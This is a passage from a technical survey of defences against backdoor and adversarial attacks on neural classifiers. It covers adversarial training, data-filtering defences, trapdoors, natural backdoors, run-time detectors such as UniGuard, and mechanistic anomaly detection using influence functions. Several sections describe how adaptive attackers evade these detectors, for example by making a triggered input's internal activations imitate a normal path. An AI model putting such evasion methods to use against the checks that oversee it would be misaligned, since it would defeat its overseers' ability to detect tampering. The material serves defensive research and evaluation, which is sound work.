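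The direction of the changes matters too. Gao and colleagues compared adversarial spatial shifts with random ones that reduced the model's accuracy by about the same amount. With the random shifts, BadNets still had a success rate of 45%.

A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined pixel changes of up to 2/255 with spatial shifts. This reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to about 57%, and one version of Blend still succeeded 22.9% of the time. As with combining narrow detectors, each addition has a drawback, and the defender still has to guess the form of the trigger.

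PUD could remove BadNets, which ordinary adversarial training couldn't prevent, probably because the two methods train on different labels. In ordinary adversarial training on poisoned data, every triggered image has the attacker's label, so the training strengthens the backdoor. PUD first removes most of those images, then gives the rest of its adversarial examples correct labels.

High robust accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 with BadNets, then adversarially trained a model on the data with changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 45.3% for a model trained on clean data, but the backdoor worked every time. The Trojan and input-aware attacks also survived, while Blend, WaNet and ISSBA succeeded less than 8% of the time.

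### Sorting images by how hard they are to attack

Zhao and Wressnegger noticed that the triggers which survive adversarial training have a weakness. They are so strong that a small adversarial change can't move a poisoned image away from the target label, although it easily changes the label of most clean images. Their defence, A-ABL, uses this in three stages:

1. Train a model normally on all the data for 20 passes.
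2. Attack every training image with changes of up to 2/255, and discard those whose labels resist. An automatic threshold separates the two groups.
3. Train a new model on the remaining images with adversarial training, allowing changes of up to 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, the second stage reduced the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 0.13% for BadNets but left it at 10% for Blend. This didn't matter because the third stage suppresses Blend. Across seven attacks, the attack success rate averaged 3.0% and was at most 6.9%, and robust accuracy was 47.2%. Clean accuracy was 82.9%, about the same as with adversarial training alone and roughly ten points lower than with normal training.

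A-ABL needs no clean data and defends against both attacks, so it is an alternative to PUD for someone who controls the training. It would be most vulnerable to a trigger weak enough to remain in the data after the second stage but strong enough to survive the third. The input-aware attack came closest to this. Only 0.32% of the remaining images were poisoned, but a model trained normally on them still had an attack success rate of 99.9%. Adversarial training reduced this to 6.9%.

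*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a method based on a similar observation. The method counts how many steps PGD needs to change an image's label. Poisoned images need more steps than clean ones, and when their labels change, at least 40% return to their true class. An adversarial change to a poisoned image tends to deactivate the backdoor, the reverse of Niu and colleagues' finding that an adversarial change to a clean image tends to activate it.

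The method ranks all training images by the number of steps, adjusted to exaggerate the difference between clean and poisoned images. It relabels the top 20% with the classes PGD moved them to and trains a model. It then repeats this with the top 18%, 16% and so on, until clean accuracy is close to the backdoored model's. With 10% of the data poisoned, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 0.3%, while average clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.3%.

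The smallest share the method tries is 2%, or 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If an attacker had poisoned only 50 of them, at least 950 clean images would get wrong labels. Yin and colleagues also found that the defence was less effective when 1% of the data was poisoned, because the two groups were harder to separate.

The two studies disagree about Blend. Yin and colleagues found 97% of its poisoned images with their ranking, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger's threshold removed only about a tenth, no more than removing the same number of images at random would have. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes), which they say would weaken the backdoors. Counting steps may also reveal differences that a fixed limit of 2/255 hides. Yin and colleagues use adversarial examples to defend against backdoors,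 but they did not measure robust accuracy, so their method is not known to protect against both attacks.

### Planting a backdoor as a trap

If a backdoor attracts adversarial examples, a defender can plant one deliberately to catch them. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) calls such a backdoor a trapdoor. The defender trains the model to associate a secret pattern with a label. An attacker who follows the gradient towards that label should end up near the trapdoor, and the defender flags inputs whose activations resemble those caused by the secret pattern.

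The detector did well against a range of strong attacks, including some by attackers who knew about the trapdoors. But before the final version of the paper, Shan and colleagues worked with an outside researcher to design attacks specifically against trapdoors, and these weakened the defence. An attacker who knows about the trapdoors can search for adversarial inputs that avoid them.

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) uses a planted backdoor to disrupt adversarial examples instead of detecting them. The defender trains the model so that a secret trigger changes its answer from the correct class to another, following a secret table. The system adds the trigger to every input and uses the table to convert the answer back to the original class. An adversarial change designed without the trigger should no longer work. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), an attacker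 first recovered the trigger and table, then made adversarial examples for the complete system. The defence was no more robust than an undefended model.

Attackers can also combine the two methods. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change both the input and the model, and optimises the trigger and the backdoored model together. Testing a defence on each attack separately may therefore miss the worst case.

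### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model trained without an attacker may still contain backdoors, so a repair method that returns a model to that state, which is usually considered success, may leave it with backdoors too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. They searched for fixed transformations that would make a model misclassify most inputs while a person would still recognise them. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

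A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. A planted trigger that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a film-review sentiment model, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

These natural backdoors share features with both attacks. Like adversarial examples, they arise without anyone tampering with the training, but one trigger works on many inputs, as with a planted backdoor. They most resemble universal adversarial perturbations, each of which is a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images. Natural backdoors also include visible patches, distortions and changes of style, so training against faint changes doesn't remove them all. Tao and colleagues report that retraining a model on the triggers they found removed the backdoors they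 studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Natural backdoors also complicate the evaluation of model detectors. If Neural Cleanse finds a small working trigger in a model that nobody tampered with, standard tests count this as a false positive, but the trigger is a real vulnerability for a user worried about misuse.

### What average accuracy can hide

Researchers judge nearly all repairs by attack success and average clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a good average can conceal serious damage to individual classes. If a repair reduces accuracy by δ points on one of C equally large classes and changes nothing else, the average falls by only δ/C. Gains in other classes can offset that drop completely.

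They tested six repair methods against three attacks. For each method, they chose the version with the best average accuracy among those that reduced attack success to 10% or less, and only then looked at individual classes. On CIFAR-100, a method that prunes neurons cut the success rate of BadNets to 5.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points, but accuracy on the backdoor's target class fell by 52 points. In another case, the repair almost completely removed an input-aware backdoor and raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 25 points.

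In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class was not the worst-affected class in any of the repeated runs. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes, so checking a fixed list of vulnerable classes wouldn't be enough.

PUD was not among the six methods. It lowered accuracy for Blend on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.6 points, which could mean a small loss in every class or a loss of 26 points in one. The target class is especially important to check, because PUD trains the model to give other labels to many images that it had assigned to that class. Results for each class would show how the loss is distributed, and robust accuracy should be reported by class too.

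A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone were only dormant. In one, the backdoor quickly recovered after the repair, and in the other, attackers could reactivate it. A user who keeps training a repaired model on new data would therefore need to test it again.

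## Watching a model's layers for both attacks at run time

A run-time detector does not change the model, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that repair usually causes. By 2020, researchers had built many such detectors for adversarial examples. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such detectors would also catch inputs containing a backdoor trigger.

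### Four detectors put to a second use

They chose four methods:

- Model mutation adds random noise to some of the model's weights, which gives 100 slightly different models, and counts how many of them change the query's label. An adversarial example usually lies just past a decision boundary, so a little noise is enough to change its label. A triggered input usually lies far from any boundary, so it keeps its label even under noise that changes the labels of most normal inputs.
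- Activation space trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations and follows the query's label from layer to layer. Let pᵢ be the share of normal inputs whose label changes at layer i. The score adds log pᵢ if the query's label changes there and log(1 − pᵢ) if it doesn't, so a low total means that the label changed where normal labels rarely do.
- Kernel density estimation, one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded, looks for queries whose last-layer activations are far from those of the predicted class.
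- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the query's distances r₁ to r_k from its k nearest neighbours with the predicted label.

The LID formula is

LID = −1 / ((1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_k))

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, and four at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give a LID of 26. A query outside the region of normal examples tends to be about equally far from all its neighbours, so it gets a high LID.

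Jin and colleagues made adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack and planted BadNets-style backdoors in models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. These are the AUROCs:

| Data and attack | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Digits, white square | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
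| Traffic signs, adversarial | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Faces, adversarial | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Kernel density estimation and LID were better at detecting the square triggers than the adversarial examples they were designed for. Jin and colleagues explain that a trigger has to work on every image, so it pushes inputs further from normal ones than an adversarial change does. The watermark, which covers the whole face, was harder for both methods to detect. Activation space was the most consistent of the four methods, and its lowest score was 0.85.

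Other detectors of adversarial examples didn't transfer to backdoor attacks. Feature Squeezing failed because a median filter, which smooths away adversarial noise, left the triggers working. A method that takes a vote among randomly altered copies of the query failed for much the same reason.

The four methods also did fairly well on more advanced attacks. LID had an AUROC of at least 0.90 for the input-aware backdoor on all three datasets. One of the other backdoors is a poor test because it cut the face model's accuracy on clean images from 96% to 36%, so no user would have accepted that model.

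Jin and colleagues summarised their results as AUROCs rather than detection rates at a preset false positive rate, and chose some settings for each dataset by trial and error. They assumed access to 1,000 harmless examples and left adaptive attacks to future work.

### Which detector was first?

Fu and colleagues call UniGuard, published in June 2025, the first unified framework for detecting both attacks as queries arrive. Jin and colleagues had already claimed to be the first to show that one approach could defeat both, but Fu and colleagues don't cite their paper. Of Jin and colleagues' four methods, only model mutation needs a separate test for each attack. The activation space, kernel density estimation and LID methods each use one procedure for both, and Jin and colleagues also propose a single threshold for the last two. The activation space method even follows the query through the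 layers, which is UniGuard's central idea.

UniGuard goes further than the four older methods in some ways. Its evaluation uses preset false positive rates and includes source-specific backdoors and seven kinds of adversarial example. It also works without the predicted label, which the older methods all use in some form, so it can protect models that output a number instead of a class.

### How UniGuard works

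The detector learns only from harmless reference examples. For ResNet18, a common image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run each reference image through the model and record the output of every convolutional layer. The first of these outputs has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers and the last has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192.
2. Compress each output to 400 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Each image is now a sequence of 18 vectors of equal length.
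3. Treat the sequence as a time series, with each layer as a moment in time, and train an LSTM autoencoder on it. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Its encoder compresses the 7,200 numbers into a code z of 60 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the sequence from z. After training, discard the decoder.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to z, which describes its 60 numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
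5. Fit Deep SVDD to the transformed codes, and set the threshold for the desired false positive rate.

A query then goes through the same steps. Most of the work is in step 2, which can start while the model is still computing its later layers.

The Fourier transform is harder to justify than the other steps. Engineers use it on signals whose values are ordered in time, but by step 4 the data is no longer a time series. The 60 numbers in z have no natural order, and reordering them would change the spectrum without changing the information, so only experiments can justify this step.

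Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD, which trains a network φ to map normal examples into a small sphere. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the steps. The method first trains an autoencoder on the normal examples and takes the average of their codes as the centre c. It then adjusts the weights W of the encoder to minimise

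(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖²

The first term pulls the n normal examples towards the centre, and the second keeps the weights of each layer ℓ small. The score of a new input x is ‖φ(x; W) − c‖², its squared distance from the centre, and the threshold is the squared radius of the sphere.

This objective has a trivial solution, a network that maps every input to c, which makes the first term zero but detects nothing. The original method prevents this by leaving out bias terms and restricting the activation functions, as *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class* (2020) explains.

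A sphere can also describe normal data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD pulls examples towards the centre but doesn't make them fill the sphere, so large regions inside it may contain no normal examples. Deep SVDD counts an attack that lands in one of these regions as normal.

### Does an attacked input have to take an unusual path?

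Like TED, UniGuard assumes that a picture of a cat which the model labels "ship" must leave the normal path somewhere. The attacked picture's path must differ from the clean picture's, or the label would not change, but UniGuard does not have the clean picture. It compares the query with reference images, some of which are real ships, and the attacked cat's path is not guaranteed to differ from all of theirs.

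Suppose a model has two layers that each produce one number. If cats are near (0, 0) and ships near (1, 1), an attacked cat at (0, 1) is far from both groups and easy to detect. Now suppose the first layer responds mostly to background brightness, so cats and ships both range from 0 to 1 there, and only the second layer separates them. The attacked cat at (0, 1) then looks like any ship against a dark background. The premise therefore holds only if early layers already distinguish the classes, at least in combination with later ones.

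An attacker can also imitate a normal path deliberately. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an imperceptible change can make an image's internal representation mimic that of a different natural image. The attacker picks a layer ℓ and a guide image g from another class, then looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖h_ℓ(x′) − h_ℓ(g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

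where h_ℓ gives the activations at layer ℓ. If the match were exact, it would be exact at every later layer too, because each layer computes its output from the one before (as long as no connection bypasses ℓ). Only the layers before ℓ could then give the attack away.

Ordinary adversarial examples already do this to some extent. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that many of them were far from real images of their original class. The great majority were closer to the target class than the two classes are to each other on average.

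The best evidence for the premise comes from *TED-LaST*, which adds up how much TED's nearest-neighbour rank K_ℓ(x) moves from layer to layer:

CTD(x) = Σ |K_{ℓ+1}(x) − K_ℓ(x)|

Triggered inputs tended to have a higher total than clean inputs of the target class for every attack in the comparison, including Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which are designed to be hard to detect.

But TED often missed these attacks because it fitted one detector to all classes together, so a path that was unusual for a ship could pass as normal if it was common in another class. *TED-LaST* fits a separate detector for each predicted class, using 200 clean examples per class, and gives more weight to layers where that class is more distinct from the others. On CIFAR-10, the published precision and F1 scores imply that these changes raised the detection rate from about 57% to 93% for Adaptive-Blend and from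 about 70% to 91% for Adaptive-Patch, with false positive rates of 5% to 8% in all cases.

UniGuard has the same weakness in principle, since it fits one sphere to all classes. The same remedy would require the predicted label, which Fu and colleagues avoid using so that the method also works for models without classes. They did not test UniGuard on Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

### What UniGuard caught

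UniGuard performed very well on the attacks it was tested against. On CIFAR-10, with a preset false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.2% of BadNets inputs, 99.3% of WaNet, 98.7% of ISSBA, 99.4% of Blend and 99.0% of SSDT. The actual false positive rate was between 0.6% and 1.0%. TED had caught only about half of the Blend and ISSBA inputs.

Fu and colleagues tested adversarial examples on a clean model and on each of the five backdoored ones, again with a preset rate of 1%:

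| Attack | Detected, clean model | Detected, five backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.1% | 97.0–98.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 98.2% | 96.4–97.9% |
| PGD | 97.3% | 96.3–98.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 96.0–97.3% |
| JSMA | 98.4% | 96.8–98.6% |
| DeepFool | 97.5% | 96.4–98.0% |
| Boundary | 96.4% | 96.5–99.3% |

(The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps.) The rates vary little between attacks, whereas ContraNet and NIC did well only on PGD. Results were similar for ResNet152, a much deeper network, and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

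UniGuard also worked on audio and text. In a model that recognises spoken digits, the trigger was a one-second cough at the start of the recording, and UniGuard caught 99.5% of triggered recordings. In a film-review classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, the trigger was the word "do" at the start of the text, and UniGuard caught 97.9% of triggered reviews. It also caught more than 97% of adversarial examples in both audio and text.

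The regression test used a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. A white square made the model output an age of 50, and UniGuard caught 99.95% of the photographs with the square. An adversarial change counted as an attack if it moved the estimate by more than four years, and UniGuard detected up to 97.2% of these attacks. Both detection rates are for a preset false positive rate of 1%.

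*DADet Safeguarding Image Conditional Diffusion Models against Adversarial and Backdoor* (2025) uses one procedure to detect both attacks on diffusion models that are guided by an input picture. These models turn random noise into a new picture step by step, and the detector looks for anomalies in how they remove the noise.

### Which parts do the work

Fu and colleagues removed parts of UniGuard one at a time and tested it on SSDT. Without the LSTM autoencoder, the detection rate fell from 99.0% to 1.8% at a preset false positive rate of 1%, hardly better than flagging inputs at random. Deep SVDD evidently could not separate the paths of attacked inputs from those of clean ones using the compressed activations alone.

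They conclude that the order of the layers carries the important information. But removing the autoencoder removes both the sequential reading and the compression from 7,200 numbers to 60, so the problem may instead be that Deep SVDD copes badly with thousands of dimensions. Testing an ordinary autoencoder that compresses all the layers together, rather than as a sequence, would show which explanation is right.

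Without the Fourier transform, UniGuard caught just as many attacks, but its false positive rate rose from about 1% to 4%. The transform seems to help UniGuard recognise harmless inputs, but it is unclear why.

Another test supports following the whole path. When UniGuard used only five layers, it did best with layers spread evenly through the network, rather than the first five or the last five. With the evenly spread layers, it caught 99.3% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.8%. When it used every second layer, the false positive rate was 1.6%.

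UniGuard also needs little reference data to detect attacks. With 100 harmless examples, it still caught at least 99% of attacks, but its false positive rate was 4% instead of the preset 1%. Part of the excess could be chance, but a sphere fitted to 100 examples is also likely to fit those examples better than new ones. UMAP needs a few hundred examples to give stable results, so Fu and colleagues recommend using principal component analysis for smaller sets, or fitting UMAP on a similar dataset such as CIFAR-100.

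### The adaptive tests

Fu and colleagues also played an attacker who knows about UniGuard. For the backdoor test, they used SSDT and added a term to the training loss:

L = L_backdoor + ‖z(x_t) − z(x)‖

Here x_t is the triggered image, x is its clean version and z is the 60-number code. The attacker had the defender's own encoder and trained until the distance was below 0.000012. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point, and the backdoor worked almost as well as before. UniGuard, set to a false positive rate of 5%, caught 89.35% of the triggered images, with an actual false positive rate of 8.33%. When the attacker had to train a substitute encoder with a different code length, the detection rate was 91.42%.

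For adversarial examples, the attacker required the altered image's code to stay within 0.00000065 of the original image's code. This requirement cut the share of 2,000 images that the attacker could turn into adversarial examples from 85% to 16%. UniGuard caught 87.25% of JSMA examples, with a false positive rate of 7.56%.

These figures are respectable, and for JSMA, ContraNet did much worse even without an attacker trying to evade it. But UniGuard's miss rate for SSDT rose from 0.45% to 10.65%. At the higher rate, if the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends seven triggered images is more likely than not to get at least one past the detector.

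A better attack would probably do more damage, because this one has an awkward goal. It tries to make an image of a cat with a trigger follow the path of the same image without the trigger, yet be classified as a ship. UniGuard would accept any normal path, so the attacker could instead imitate a real ship's, which already leads to the desired classification. Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing a natural image from another class and matching its features, as Sabour and colleagues did, and found this effective against many detectors. They also warn that an attack whose loss is a poor proxy for success can fail even if it minimises that loss as far as possible.

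Everything UniGuard does after step 3 depends only on the code z. If an attacked image and its clean version had almost identical codes, they would get almost identical scores, and UniGuard would flag attacked images about as often as harmless ones, or roughly 8% of the time. It flagged nearly 90% of them, so the codes must still have differed enough to affect the scores. Perhaps the codes are so small that even these tiny distances are large in comparison, or the backdoor attack met its limit in training but not on new images.

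In the adversarial test, too, meeting the added requirement gave the attacker a small gain at best, and most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded failed. Attacks succeeded on 16% of the 2,000 images, or 320, and about 41 of these got past UniGuard. Without the requirement, 1,700 would have succeeded. UniGuard missed between 0.05% and 2.1% of ordinary JSMA examples at the same preset rate, depending on the model, so between 1 and 36 of these would have got past it.

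Two details need explaining before anyone relies on these results. An attacker who makes adversarial examples changes neither the model nor the harmless inputs, so the attack can't be why the false positive rate was 7.56% instead of 5%. Fu and colleagues also don't say how they computed gradients through UMAP, which has no simple formula for placing a new point. Tramèr and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A poor approximation would weaken the attack without making the detector more secure.

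Fu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may appear and that they have not proved that attacked paths must be distinguishable. No one seems to have independently replicated or attacked UniGuard since. A more demanding test would aim each attacked image at the codes of several real images from the target class. For backdoors, the same attacker could pull triggered images towards the target class during training.

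### UniGuard and the four premises

UniGuard needs no examples of attacks and assumes nothing about the size or shape of a trigger. It therefore mostly avoids assuming that the attack is of a known kind, and its similar results across twelve attacks support this. It still assumes that an attack leaves a visible trace, but it looks for that trace in the path through the layers instead of in a single layer or the output.

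The defender still needs clean reference data, because UMAP, the encoder and the sphere all learn what is normal from it. Fu and colleagues tested smaller reference sets but not contaminated ones.

The harmless test inputs also came from the same datasets as the reference examples, so the close match between preset and actual false positive rates is little evidence of how UniGuard would perform after a distribution shift. Deep SVDD on its own handled new robot tasks badly in the *TMT* experiments. UniGuard gives it different inputs and might do better, but a shift could disrupt the compression and the encoder as well as the sphere, and a new threshold would not repair those. An easy first check would be to fit UniGuard on CIFAR-10 and count its false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

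## Asking whether trusted examples explain a model's output

UniGuard and TED look for signs of an attack in a model's activations. A defender can instead ask whether the model produced its output for the usual reason. Paul Christiano set out this idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group.

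In his example, a model predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that comes from unusual internal processing, whatever the cause.

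This covers both backdoors and adversarial examples. A model normally labels a picture "ship" because of the features it has learned from ships. With a backdoor trigger, the label comes from a planted rule, and with an adversarial example it comes from many faint changes that add up. The defender only has to know what normal processing is. An unusual input is not an anomaly in this sense if the model processes it in the ordinary way. ARC recommends backdoors as a test problem because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms.

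The definition excludes attacks that work for the normal reason. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of adding a tennis ball to a picture is probably one, since the model presumably recognises the ball as it would any other.

### Influence functions

ARC had no working method for finding why a model produced a given output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a substitute based on the idea that if two inputs rely on the same parts of a model, small changes to the weights should affect the model's outputs on both in similar ways.

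They measure this with influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a single training example affects a fitted model. Suppose training example i counts βᵢ times in the total loss, where βᵢ is normally 1. Its influence on some quantity φ, such as the loss on another example, is the rate at which φ changes as βᵢ increases:

influence = dφ/dβᵢ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A negative influence means that giving example i more weight in training lowers the other loss.

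For a large network, H is too big to compute and usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by considering a random cloud of weights around the trained ones. The influence then becomes

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

so two examples influence each other strongly if their losses rise and fall together as the weights vary.

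Some evidence suggests that this reflects shared processing. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97. In theory, the covariance between two tasks should be zero if they use separate sets of weights. The measured covariances were close to zero between addition and division examples, and much larger within each task.

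### Computing the score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method needs a model whose gradients the defender can compute and some harmless reference data:

1. Split the reference data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a trusted set, which serves for comparison.
2. Start from the trained weights θ* and take many small steps. Each step reduces the loss on part of the sampling set, pulls the weights back towards θ*, and adds random noise. The weights then wander around θ* without losing much accuracy.
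3. At each step, record the loss on every trusted example and on the query. The query has no known label, so use the one that the original model gave it.
4. Calculate the correlation between the query's losses and those of each trusted example.
5. Average the correlations within each class of the trusted set and take the highest average.

The score for a query x is therefore

S(x) = max over c of (1/n_c) Σ Corr(ℓ_z, ℓₓ)

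where the sum runs over the n_c trusted examples z in class c. As with STRIP, a low value is suspicious, here because it means that the query behaves like none of the trusted classes. A simpler version averages over the whole trusted set.

Suppose the weights take five steps, with these losses:

| Step | Trusted ship | Normal query | Anomalous query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
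| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

To compute the correlation, we subtract each column's mean from its values, multiply the two columns' deviations at each step, and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. This gives 0.11/√(0.10 × 0.14) = 0.93 for the normal query and 0.16/√(0.10 × 8.0) = 0.18 for the anomalous one.

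The covariance would have been misleading here. It is 0.022 for the normal query and 0.032 for the anomalous one, simply because the anomalous query's losses vary so much. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs do tend to have more variable losses, so they use correlations. They also tried a concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in mean and variance:

2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

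In the example, it is 0.76 for the normal query and 0.01 for the anomalous one.

Five steps are far too few in practice, since two unrelated series of that length have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in twenty. The method's results were unstable with fewer than 100 steps and became stable after about 250. The main image experiments used 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

Model mutation, which Jin and colleagues tested, also changes the weights at random, but it needs a separate test for each attack. A correlation score needs no separate tests, because it doesn't depend on whether an attack is fragile or stable.

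### Why a hidden rule should stand apart

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why a backdoor should produce low correlations:

1. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately gᵀΣg′. Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, and Σ describes how far the sampled weights spread in each direction.
2. Some directions are sharp, meaning that a small step along them changes the loss on trusted data a lot. Others are flat. The gradients of normal inputs lie mainly in sharp directions.
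3. A planted rule that used sharp directions would disturb normal predictions, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage. A stealthy rule must therefore lie in flat directions, as must the gradients of the inputs that set it off.
4. Σ doesn't mix the two kinds of direction, so a gradient that lies entirely in sharp directions has zero covariance with one that lies entirely in flat directions.

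The first premise relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for neural networks, because it requires every direction to have some curvature. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the argument as geometric intuition. They also say that assuming complete separation is too strong, because real gradients leak from one kind of direction into the other.

Even a little leakage can matter, because the sampled weights vary most in flat directions. Suppose there is one sharp direction and one flat one, and the variance of the weights is ten times larger in the flat one. A trusted example has the gradient (3, 1), with the sharp component first, and a triggered input has (1, 3). Only a tenth of the trusted gradient's squared length is in the flat direction, but the correlation is

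(1×3×1 + 10×1×3) / √((9 + 10)(1 + 90)) = 0.79

If the two flat components had opposite signs, it would be −0.65. A real network has many flat directions, so the method works best if the agreements and disagreements in sign roughly cancel out.

To allow for leakage, Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal gradients than with anomalous ones, and A measures how much more strongly the anomalous losses respond to the sampled changes. They checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. As the theory predicts, the triggered gradients were spread over more directions: 1,605 directions accounted for 90% of their squared length, compared with 208 for the normal gradients. But R²A was only 1.15, which implies that normal inputs correlate with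 trusted data just 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. The 7% figure assumes that all the gradients agree in sign. In the experiment, triggered inputs agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than normal inputs did, which should widen the gap.

The third premise is about a rule that someone has hidden. An adversarial example needs no such rule, because it exploits weights that the model learned without tampering. Normal predictions may well depend on those weights, so the argument gives little reason to expect the method to detect adversarial examples.

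### Results on backdoors

The main tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image models, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared defences by their defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If either fall is negative, it counts as zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so ratings should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero. For an accurate model and an attack that nearly always works, a detector's rating is roughly (1 + d − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. A rating of 0.93 could mean that the detector catches 90% of attacks with 4% false positives, which would produce about 40,000 false alarms a day in the service with a million daily inputs.

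With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the method had an average rating of 0.93. STRIP had the highest average of the seven earlier defences, at 0.83. These are the averages by dataset:

| Dataset | STRIP | Mean correlation | Highest class correlation | Highest class concordance | Batch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
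| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The batch score needs all the queries at once. It treats one minus the correlation as a distance, uses UMAP to place all the inputs on a map, and measures how far each query is from its ten nearest trusted examples. This helps because triggered inputs correlate with one another and form clusters. But nearly half of each test batch was triggered. If only 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, a batch would usually contain too few attacks to form a cluster.

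The best version for single queries depends on the dataset, and a defender would have to choose one without knowing the attack. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the two correlation scores were rated 0.500, no better than no defence. The concordance score was rated 0.765 and Neural Cleanse 0.958.

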